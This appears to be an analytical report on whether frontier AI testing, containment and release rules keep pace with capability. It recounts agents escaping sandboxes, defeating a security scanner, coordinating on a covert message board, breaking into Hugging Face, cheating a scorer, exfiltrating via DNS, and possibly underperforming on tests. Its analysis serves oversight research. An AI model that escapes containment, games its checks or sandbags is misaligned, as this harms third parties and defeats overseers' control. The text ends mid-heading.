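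A model's awareness of being tested may also affect its results on capability tests. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's broader biology tests. Among the outside testers, Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found both gains and losses. Thezvi suspects that the model detected the tests and deliberately underperformed. But the testers set different tasks, which alone could explain the disagreement. This uncertainty makes it harder for a developer to show that its model is still below the Critical threshold in biology.

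### Failures that no test had covered

A model can also fail in a way that nobody thought to test. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. In July, OpenAI described what else the model had done during limited, monitored use inside the company.

In one internal evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post the results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's instructions. The sandbox should have prevented this, but after an hour the model found a weakness in it and published the entry. OpenAI quickly closed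 the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record submissions cite it. One of those came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating on the same contest.

Earlier OpenAI models gave up on posting to GitHub when the sandbox stopped them. A tester could have concluded that they respected the sandbox, when they only lacked the persistence to get out. That conclusion would have seemed to be about the models' behaviour, but it would have been based on their inability.

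In a second case, the model noticed that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions, and it tried to recover them from the software behind the evaluation. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, but it then got past the scanner. It told the user what it was doing.

OpenAI's tests before deployment had captured neither failure, and the company paused internal access to the model. It designed the tests that it built from these incidents to resemble real use in their length and in the kind of work involved. It also made other changes:

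- Staff trained the model to remember its instructions better, because they had found that models lost track of them during long tasks.
- They added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can pause it and alert the user.
- They made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

OpenAI replayed earlier cases and rated everything the new monitor missed as low severity. In one missed case, the model tried to shut down every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out before it ran. In another, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried and failed to get into some that belonged to other employees. If the ratings reflected the damage done, they depended partly on luck, such as the command timing out.

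The replay was limited in other ways too. The model did not necessarily attempt the same action again, because its behaviour is partly random and staff could not recreate each environment perfectly. OpenAI had also designed the monitor after studying these failures, so the replay could not test how well the monitor would catch new ones. Better evidence comes from the several weeks after OpenAI restored access, when it observed no serious circumvention, although this also depends on how well its monitoring worked.

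### Whether new tests arrive in time

Developers can reply that somebody replaced the old tests each time. METR enlarged its suite in January and again in November. OpenAI built tests from its long-running model's failures before restoring access. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, it wrote the test of permitted scope in time to use it on GPT-6 Astra. On this view, it is normal for tests to become outdated, as long as better ones replace them before the next release.

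New tests can be ready before a stronger model needs them, as METR's January tasks were for Claude Opus 4.6. But more than six months passed between METR's warning in May and its November update, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in that time. Both of OpenAI's new tests arrived before wider access or a new release, but after incidents with the first model that needed them. Whether they were late depends on when the danger begins. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. If he is right, a test that is ready just before release may be too late.

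Outsiders could tell whether tests were updated before a risk appeared if they knew, for each kind of failure, when a model first became capable of it, when a suitable test came into use, and when the failure first happened. The update came before the risk if the best models still failed the new capability test when testers introduced it, and the developer ran the test before its own staff used the next model. It came afterwards if testers wrote the test in response to an incident. Developers could also publish the share of their incidents that an existing test had predicted. If that share rose over several generations, the tests would be catching up with the models. Developers could also set some incidents aside while designing new tests, then check whether the tests would have caught them.

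Testers also need time and money. METR says one time-horizon evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, mostly because people must deal with technical faults and check suspected cheating. Some outside testers told Axios that developers now give them days instead of weeks. These testers often share a single connection to the model with others and soon reach its usage limit. Chan says companies choose whether to grant access, so testers have to stay on good terms with them.

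Harder tests also cost more to build. A client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find serious, unpublished flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, says that to do this responsibly he would have to buy information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Models might eventually reduce these costs by writing the tests themselves. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its November update, but its staff found none of the results useful.

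## Does security that held weaker models still hold stronger ones?

To measure how well a model can hack, testers have to let it try in an environment meant to contain it, and a better hacker is harder to contain. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped such an environment during a test and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI partly blames how capable its models had become, but its staff had also seen signs of trouble for weeks and kept the tests running.

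### Keeping thieves out and models in

Security at a frontier developer means protecting the weights from thieves and containing models under test. In containment, the attacker is the model itself.

Model weights get harder to secure as models improve because more valuable weights attract better-funded thieves, as Anthropic found in April. The thieves may also have better tools. In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI warns organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction. It expects attackers to start using groups of AI agents and considers this a credible near-term threat. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this warning because it offers its models to defenders, but its own agents had just shown that such an attack was possible.

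Containment gets harder for a different reason, which is that a model trying to get out can look for a weakness in each barrier in turn and use any it finds every time. A chemical plant's barriers, by contrast, fail at random. Developers also run many copies of a model at once. If one agent in 10,000 could find a way out, the chance of an escape would be about 1 per cent in a test with 100 agents and about 86 per cent in a test with 20,000. If the agents can communicate, one that finds a way out can share it with the rest.

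A model that leaves its test environment may already be inside the developer's network, past the defences meant to stop outsiders. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that in July the agents read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. So a containment failure can also put the model's weights at risk. After the incident, OpenAI moved the weights of the model mainly responsible into restricted storage and removed the copies researchers had been using.

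### The Hugging Face incident

In early July, according to Redwood Research, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. For each task, an agent has to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

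To find out the most its models could do, OpenAI ran the test without the filters that stop customers' models from hacking, and with models that refused less often (OpenAI, 2026). The agents also had neither the standing instructions that tell a customer's model to stay within bounds nor the second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI relied on isolation instead. It gave the agents no direct internet access and intended each to work alone.

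Switching off the filters makes sense because a test with them on would measure the filters as well as the model. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning and alerts staff doesn't make the model any worse at hacking. OpenAI already used such monitors on many of its training runs and on most internal coding work, but not on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

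The isolation had begun to fail in May, when agents in training started leaving messages for one another on an internal service and some reached the internet. Late that month, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using both this improvised message board and unauthorized internet access.

On 27 June a security tool alerted staff to suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI does not give their reasons. They may have expected network scanning during a hacking test, so an alert that would worry a bank's security team looked normal to them. If so, the decision resembles the normalised deviance that Vaughan described.

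The agents carried on for another week, until their heavy use of the internal service made it fail on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, fixed the weaknesses they had found and rebuilt the service. But the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new message board.

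Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

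OpenAI discovered its part in the attack only because the agents had also been attacking OpenAI. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's internal systems, and the company began stopping the tests. On 20 July it found that credentials its agents had collected matched those stolen from Hugging Face, and it announced this the next day.

The events of late May, 27 June and 5 July were near misses in Cook and Rasmussen's terms, because the agents had crossed limits that OpenAI had set. After the 5 July event, staff tried to get back inside those limits, but they repaired a damaged service and then ran the same kind of test again, still without the monitor.

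### What the investigations found

OpenAI traces the agents' behaviour partly to training. In some training tasks, models had earned rewards by cheating or by probing systems they were not supposed to touch, which made them more likely to do so again. The test made matters worse because it included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved before. OpenAI had also let some agents reason for far longer than its customers can let them, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to find the board.

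OpenAI calls this a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". That may understate the risk of a repeat, because the events were connected. An agent that cannot solve its task and has a large budget left will keep looking for alternatives, which makes a shared message board useful to it. A developer that gives persistent models very hard tasks should expect these conditions to occur together.

OpenAI also accepts that its response was weak, though its two accounts, published on the same day, differ slightly. It writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in the summary that they "should have".

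Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat without failing. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway to help the others. The agents believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, but OpenAI's version did not, so the effort was pointless.

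There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for the researchers to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part. They warn that it made mistakes, and that they might not have noticed if it had lied. Their agreement with OpenAI also did not cover how well the company's safeguards worked or how well it responded. The main evidence on whether staff were negligent is therefore OpenAI's own account.

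### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI rebuilt its test environments so that one failed control should not expose everything behind it. It now runs risky code in separate virtual machines behind two independent layers of network isolation. It is also developing tools that use its own models to attack these defences regularly, because a setting that was secure last month may have changed since. This testing could improve as models become more capable, provided that staff act on what the models find.

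OpenAI now requires monitoring of a model's reasoning in all training and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models of the GPT-6 Astra class, it requires this monitoring whenever they use tools. Developers already make similar conditional commitments about releases, but OpenAI has applied this one to its own research.

The change most relevant to 27 June is that OpenAI now expects responders to a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Staff now need a reason to continue a run, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop one. OpenAI is also specifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. If most alerts turn out to be false, researchers will lose time to needless pauses, and staff may start to dismiss alerts quickly to avoid them. OpenAI said in July that its first emergency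 controls came "at the cost of research velocity", which is the pressure Rasmussen's model calls the cost gradient.

### Breaches in other tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to start reviewing its transcripts for similar cases on 23 July, two days later. On 30 July it reported three, in which Claude models had gained access to real systems without permission. Anthropic had switched off the models' hacking safeguards for the tests, and an outside company had misconfigured its test environment, which let the models reach the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, but then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. US Rep. Casar's office noted in a follow-up letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months.

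Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during pre-deployment tests, and Google has disclosed a breach during testing. These disclosures are not all independent evidence that models have become harder to contain. OpenAI says Irregular, the testing firm whose mistake let an OpenAI model break into a real website, has reported related incidents with other developers' models in the same environment, so one faulty set-up may account for several of the incidents. Companies also found more incidents because they had started looking for them.

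The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different kind of failure, in a hacking test where it gave agents internet access on purpose so they could download tools as a human attacker would. The test began on 25 July with the filters off, and AISI's *Incident Report* describes the conditions as deliberately permissive. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI traced 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. It noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, stopped the tests and contained the activity within about an hour.

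AISI had connected the environment to the internet on purpose, and nobody had dismissed an alert. But AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes in its summary of the institute's technical report. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI had not expected behaviour this severe. A tester who had worked only with models that used the internet to download tools might reasonably have thought no further instructions were needed.

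Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models for several weeks and briefly stopped its own hacking tests and some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Reuters reported on 31 August that the outside tests had resumed with new safeguards. Anthropic announced changes to containment, monitoring and the models themselves, as well as new rules for outside testers. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* quotes the company as attributing the incidents to a "failure of operational security" and to models that reasoned their way to a convenient conclusion and were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

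Anthropic had begun one part of this effort much earlier. Gizmodo reports that from early April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and let this work take priority over research where necessary. It did so at about the time it decided not to release Mythos to the public because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic therefore changed its practice because a model had become more capable, before it knew of any incident. But the first of its three breaches happened that month, and the engineers' work did not uncover it. Anthropic's later assessment says that its pre-release audits of its models' behaviour also gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added a test with a faulty configuration and no permitted solution.

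### Did the boundary move, or were people careless?

A sceptic can explain most of these incidents without mentioning capability. Irregular left a test connected to the internet. OpenAI's staff saw an alert and let the run continue. Organisations made mistakes like these long before frontier models existed, and the remedy is to configure systems properly and take alerts seriously. On this account, the developers and their testers crossed an unchanged safety boundary through ordinary carelessness.

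Developers can defend their security by pointing to the flaws that their models found. OpenAI says that its controls reflected its "understanding of the threat at the time" and that it had tested and validated the environment. The agents escaped through flaws that nobody had known about. A company can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about, and a model too weak to find these flaws would have stayed inside the environment.

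Negligence and a moving safety boundary can both explain the same incident. If staff had stopped the tests on 27 June and kept them off until they understood the message board, the agents would not have attacked Hugging Face two weeks later. But, as with Irregular's mistake, the harm also depended on how well the models could hack. People always make some mistakes, so an organisation's practice includes the rate at which its staff misjudge alerts or misconfigure networks. If that rate was tolerable with last year's models but isn't with this year's, the boundary has moved, even though an investigator will find a human error behind every accident.

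Without evidence, however, this reasoning could excuse almost anything. To support it, a developer would have to show that comparable mistakes had been harmless with earlier models, or at least that the same environment had contained those models.

There is little public evidence that the same security contained weaker models. OpenAI dates the first known case of an agent writing its own file to the internal service to 20 April 2026, which is consistent with earlier models having stayed within bounds. But OpenAI found that case by looking back after the incident, and older ones may have left no trace. It had also run ExploitGym on other models, since it knows that none had ever solved the 198 tasks, but its report does not compare how well the environment contained each of them. Earlier agents had plainly gone beyond their limits, although with less serious results. The Decoder reports that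 METR had documented dozens of incidents involving agents at all the major AI companies before the Hugging Face attack became public.

The July runs provide a rough comparison of two models in the same environment. About 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on the internal research model and 5 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol. How much more likely the research model's agents were to attack depends on how many agents of each kind OpenAI had launched. If the numbers were equal, they were about 19 times as likely to take part. If 5 per cent of all the agents launched ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, agents of both kinds were equally likely to take part.

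METR's transcripts allow a slightly better estimate. Of the 1,196 transcripts METR received from agents that had used the main board, 122, or about 10 per cent, were from GPT-5.6 Sol. If it supplied only 5 per cent of the attackers, its agents joined the attack about half as often as other agents once they had found the board. The figures are approximate, and agents that arrived at different times had different chances to join. The difference may also have little to do with capability. OpenAI says the two models were of comparable scale, and the research model had trained during the weeks when agents could already use a message board.

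### Holding the test fixed

Giving different models the same test is a better way to separate the effect of the model from that of the practice. AISI has done this with a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version finished it in 6 of 10.

The network was the same each time, so a defender who had relied on attackers getting stuck halfway would have lost that protection without changing anything. Such protection can disappear quickly, partly because small improvements at each step compound. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, raising an attacker's success rate at each step from about 96.3 per cent to about 98.4 per cent would double the share of attempts that finish, from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10.

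Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement between the two versions of Mythos. If both were equally good, the later one would do at least this much better by chance about 18 per cent of the time. The jump from Opus 4.6 is more convincing, although an average number of steps and a count of finished attacks are different measures. AISI told the models to attack, so the test measures only their ability, not whether they would try to leave a test environment without being asked.

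In a second AISI simulation, with OpenAI's hacking filters off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its permitted scope in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs in the same simulation. This is the most direct evidence here that a set-up can become less safe when only the model changes.

The result still does not show whether GPT-6 Astra tried to attack more often or succeeded more often when it tried. Greater willingness to attack would be a training fault that OpenAI could correct without making the model less capable, whereas greater ability would require stronger containment however well the model behaved. The simulation could harm nobody outside it, and a model that recognised this might have acted differently on a real network. OpenAI's own test of permitted scope, in which GPT-6 Astra never overstepped, gave the opposite ranking.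 The two tests differ, and the model versions may too, so neither result refutes the other.

OpenAI has also kept the test the same and changed the safeguards. After the incident, it measured how often a model attacks outside systems during ExploitGym. When it added the instructions and software that surround the model in its products, the rate fell by more than 99%. The result is preliminary and self-reported, and the next model may not respond as well to the same instructions. But it means OpenAI already had measures that could have made the July test much safer and did not use them there.

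Security that held weaker models probably did become inadequate for stronger ones, but OpenAI also left many of its available safeguards unused. Unknown flaws explain how the agents could get out on 8 July, but not why OpenAI restarted the tests the day before without its monitors, when some of its staff had already seen agents communicating and reaching the internet. OpenAI could learn more by running an older model in a copy of the original environment, cut off from every real network, with the same tasks and reasoning allowance. If the older model stayed inside, capability or training made the difference. If it also got out, the environment had never been secure and OpenAI had just been lucky before July.

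## Do release rules change as fast as capability?

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI changed the conditions under which it trains, tests and releases models. Developers revise such rules at intervals, but capability keeps growing between revisions, so a rule that is strict enough for models in spring may be too weak by autumn. Safety practices can keep up only if each revision comes soon enough and goes far enough. There are public records of changes in both capability and release rules, although capability is easier to measure than the strictness of a rule.

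### How much models improve between reviews

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures AI hacking ability by the length of the tasks models can complete on their own, based on the time a skilled person would need. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months. Three months later, it estimated that the length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either rate implied, and AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

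If task length doubles every d months, then over T months it grows by a factor of

growth = 2^(T/d)

| Time between reviews | Growth at 8 months per doubling | Growth at 4.7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.6-fold |
| 6 months | 1.7-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 12 months | 2.8-fold | 5.9-fold |

Real review cycles fall within this range. Anthropic began with three months between tests and later moved to six. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed, under European rules, to reconsider its reports on its most capable models at least every six months. OpenAI assesses the whole framework at least once a year. At the faster rate, if a model could finish a one-hour hacking task at one annual assessment, its successor could finish an almost six-hour task at the next.

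The growth estimate can also go out of date between reviews. A company that chose a six-month review cycle in November 2025 would have expected 1.7-fold growth per cycle, but by February 2026 it would have had to expect 2.4-fold growth.

METR's time horizons for general software tasks have grown quickly too, but they give a much less exact rate. The horizon rose more than fourfold between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in late 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6, in early March. But the second measurement was so uncertain that the true rise could be anywhere from twofold to 24-fold, and METR enlarged its test suite between the two measurements. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index. The index can show whether progress is speeding up, but its scale has no natural zero, so nobody can convert a rise into a number of doublings.

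None of these figures measures risk. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's warning that its evidence does not show when AI will reach particular thresholds, or how models will perform against defended business networks. The same proportional gain in task length can also add very different amounts of risk. A model that goes from 10-minute tasks to 24-minute tasks may still be unable to complete any serious attack, while the same 2.4-fold gain later may let it take over a whole network instead of one machine.

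Task length affects risk in the earlier formula indirectly, through how much work people assign to a model, how often the monitor misses a harmful attempt, and how much harm each missed attempt does. A developer might offset a 2.4-fold gain by restricting access, or find that a much smaller gain had made a new kind of attack possible. Growth in task length still helps with planning because it gives a rough idea of how different the models will be by the next review.

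### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI's rules are the easiest to put dates on, because the company announces when a model reaches one of its thresholds. In December 2025, it was already planning as though new models could reach the High level. In February 2026, it launched the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, and it confirmed the rating on 1 September.

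The first High launch and the first Critical rating were therefore about seven months apart. If task length doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about 2.8-fold in that time.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release at the High level, and also during development at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

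Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and, separately, gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. The expert-led tests are closer to the definition of Critical than a benchmark score is, but they depend more on the experts' judgement.

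OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had deployed broadly, but most users did not get its full hacking ability. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work. OpenAI planned to give more defenders this access through the Daybreak Blue programme.

For everyone else, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that the model let through fell almost fivefold, from 41 to 8.5 per cent, and separate filters could catch some of those. OpenAI also set stricter limits for accounts it considered higher-risk and added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and stops tasks that look unauthorised.

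*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI warned these safeguards might interrupt ordinary customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. A ChatGPT user might be able to review the flagged action and continue, but tasks run by software companies that connect to the model directly would stop. OpenAI accepted this risk before the release, as a developer that follows a conditional commitment should.

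On 5 November OpenAI gave a few vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model rated Critical for cybersecurity and built to find and exploit software flaws. The company planned to offer the model to every approved customer of its advanced security programme within weeks. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model had helped develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown.

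GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol followed on 17 November, only eleven weeks after OpenAI announced its first Critical model. OpenAI rated both new models Critical. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) describes Sol as an everyday assistant, available to paying subscribers and to software developers at $2 per million input tokens (the fragments of text a model reads).

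Broad access to a Critical model is reasonable if its safeguards work, and here the evidence is mixed. OpenAI called the safeguards on the GPT-6.2 models its strongest yet. But the system card, as thezvi quotes it, reports that the models had become easier to jailbreak, so OpenAI adjusted what the models refuse. Thezvi considers the problem only partly fixed.

Even effective restrictions on one company's models delay wider access to their capabilities for only a limited time. AISI found that the leading models with published weights trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months at hacking, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. If the newer gap holds, sometime between January and April 2027 anyone could download a model that matches GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability and isn't covered by OpenAI's release rules.

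### Delays that came before harm

In August, OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it tested stronger protections. It acted because its tests showed how capable Astra had become, which is how a capability threshold is meant to work. Astra had played no part in the July attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI had tightened its security requirements because of that attack, so it was only partly acting before harm. Without the attack, Astra might have been trained the same way under the old requirements.

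The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of foresight. OpenAI held the model back in late September after internal tests. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as dissatisfied with the model's performance at "staying within scope and authorization, and how it communicates back to the user". OpenAI was competing closely with Anthropic for business customers, so it had a strong commercial reason to release the model anyway.

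OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for two faults, one of which was poor reporting to the user. Less than two months later, it released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It may still report far more honestly than GPT-6.1 Astra did. An outsider would need results for GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same test to tell whether OpenAI fixed the fault or relaxed its standard.

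### Pauses that followed incidents

OpenAI paused training after the July incident. It stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it intended to release. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, when it had put new safety and security requirements in place. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

On 20 September, about three weeks after the large run restarted, a research model got out of an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. It used a badly configured DNS server, a machine that looks up internet addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that monitoring detected the behaviour in under 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours.

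If the alert counted as severe, OpenAI was about two hours over the 30-minute limit it had set in August. The company acknowledged that both its network restrictions and its automatic shutdown had failed. It had rewritten the rule within weeks of the July incident, but the equipment needed to carry it out was not yet reliable.

The company then paused training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days. It resumed on 1 October and announced this on 23 October, after making several changes:

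- Teams of AI agents tried to break out of the research environments, and staff repaired the weaknesses they found.
- Frontier models now do their reinforcement learning with a stored copy of web pages instead of the live internet.
- OpenAI improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and made continuing security tests one of the criteria for authorising new training.

The agents' attempts showed how much still needed repair. In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said the agents had found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and configuration errors in its own services. The agents used these to escape from sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI added that it had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing, which doesn't rule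 out a harder way.

No outsider had confirmed that the repairs were sufficient. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in the year had found several other weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI had therefore set the conditions for resuming and decided whether it had met them.

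Still, OpenAI's response had improved since the summer. In July, staff restarted the hacking tests within days of a break-in by agents. In September, the company stopped training its most capable models for 11 days after one of them had questioned a chatbot. In Cook and Rasmussen's terms, OpenAI had moved its marginal boundary inward and was treating a near miss as a reason to stop. In November, OpenAI also described Control Room, a system that can halt a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, though this would help little if the order came hours late.

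### Written policy and law

OpenAI's main written policy has changed more slowly than its practice. In August the company was preparing a new Preparedness Framework, but the framework is not among the nine posts listed on its *Safety* page between 7 October and 9 November, and in mid-November the company was still rating models by the existing levels. Its September proposal for safety cases is also unfinished. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and says it is still working on a framework to codify its practices.

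Rasmussen usually found that working practice fell short of the written rule. A developer is safer if its practice is stricter than its policy, but if that practice slips back, outsiders have no written rule to hold the company to.

Legal duties change more slowly still. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to TensorFeed, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and a report on each model before they deploy it. Because each developer writes its own framework, it can make its safeguards stricter without a new law, but only if it chooses to.

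Many of these duties begin when a developer deploys a model, but the July attack came mainly from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, applies to internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model evades oversight. The framework does require OpenAI to revise its report on a model if further training changes the model's capabilities or a new connection to other software increases the risk. This requirement does not depend on the calendar, so it still works if the rate of progress changes.

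New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's annual audits start in 2028, at least 16 months after the release of GPT-6 Astra. If the length of tasks that AI models can complete kept doubling every 8 months, it would grow fourfold in 16 months. If it doubled every 4.7 months, it would grow more than tenfold. Nobody knows whether either rate will last. The audits may still be useful if auditors test each control against the models then in use, instead of against requirements that lawmakers wrote for earlier models.

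Courts and voluntary agreements have moved faster than new statutes. California sued OpenAI in November, four months after the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is quick for a legal response, but a lawsuit can only respond to harm already done.

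In the same week, OpenAI named four outside organisations that will examine its models and safeguards, partly to meet its commitments under the White House Accord. METR will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run, so it may find problems before any release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September to give such assessors the same access as employees, but *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, argues that the agreements fall short of this. Another assessor, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, during which task length would grow 1.8-fold if it doubled every 4.7 months.

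### Where the rules kept up

OpenAI's record on public releases mostly supports the view that rules can keep pace with capability. It prepared for the High level before launching its first High model. Before releasing its first Critical model, it restricted access and strengthened the model's refusals. It withheld the next version because it failed internal tests.

OpenAI's record on training and testing is much weaker, partly because its framework required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, and OpenAI had given no model that rating before September. In July, agents running on less capable models broke into another company. OpenAI could have followed its framework fully and still run the tests that led to the attack. The threshold for safeguards during development was too high, because the models crossed the safety boundary before they reached it. OpenAI began requiring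 monitoring at a lower level of capability only after the attack had shown the need for it.

A company that revises its rules often may still be falling behind. Thezvi expects alignment to get harder and alignment tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he takes GPT-6.2 Astra's similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is falling behind. Keeping a stronger model as well behaved as a weaker one is arguably an achievement, but it may not be enough if each failure now does more harm.

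Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI's own announcements, which probably make the company's record look better than it is. A company has reason to publicise a delayed release, but outsiders may not hear about a test that staff cut short. Other developers may behave differently. Anthropic, for example, weakened its promise to pause in the same month that OpenAI launched its first High model.

OpenAI wrote in September that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace", and promised to slow or stop work that it could not make safe enough. Its two training pauses lasted a total of 25 days. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by about 13 per cent in 25 days. The pauses therefore gave OpenAI little extra time, and their value depends mainly on the repairs staff completed during them.

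## What must change in Rasmussen's model

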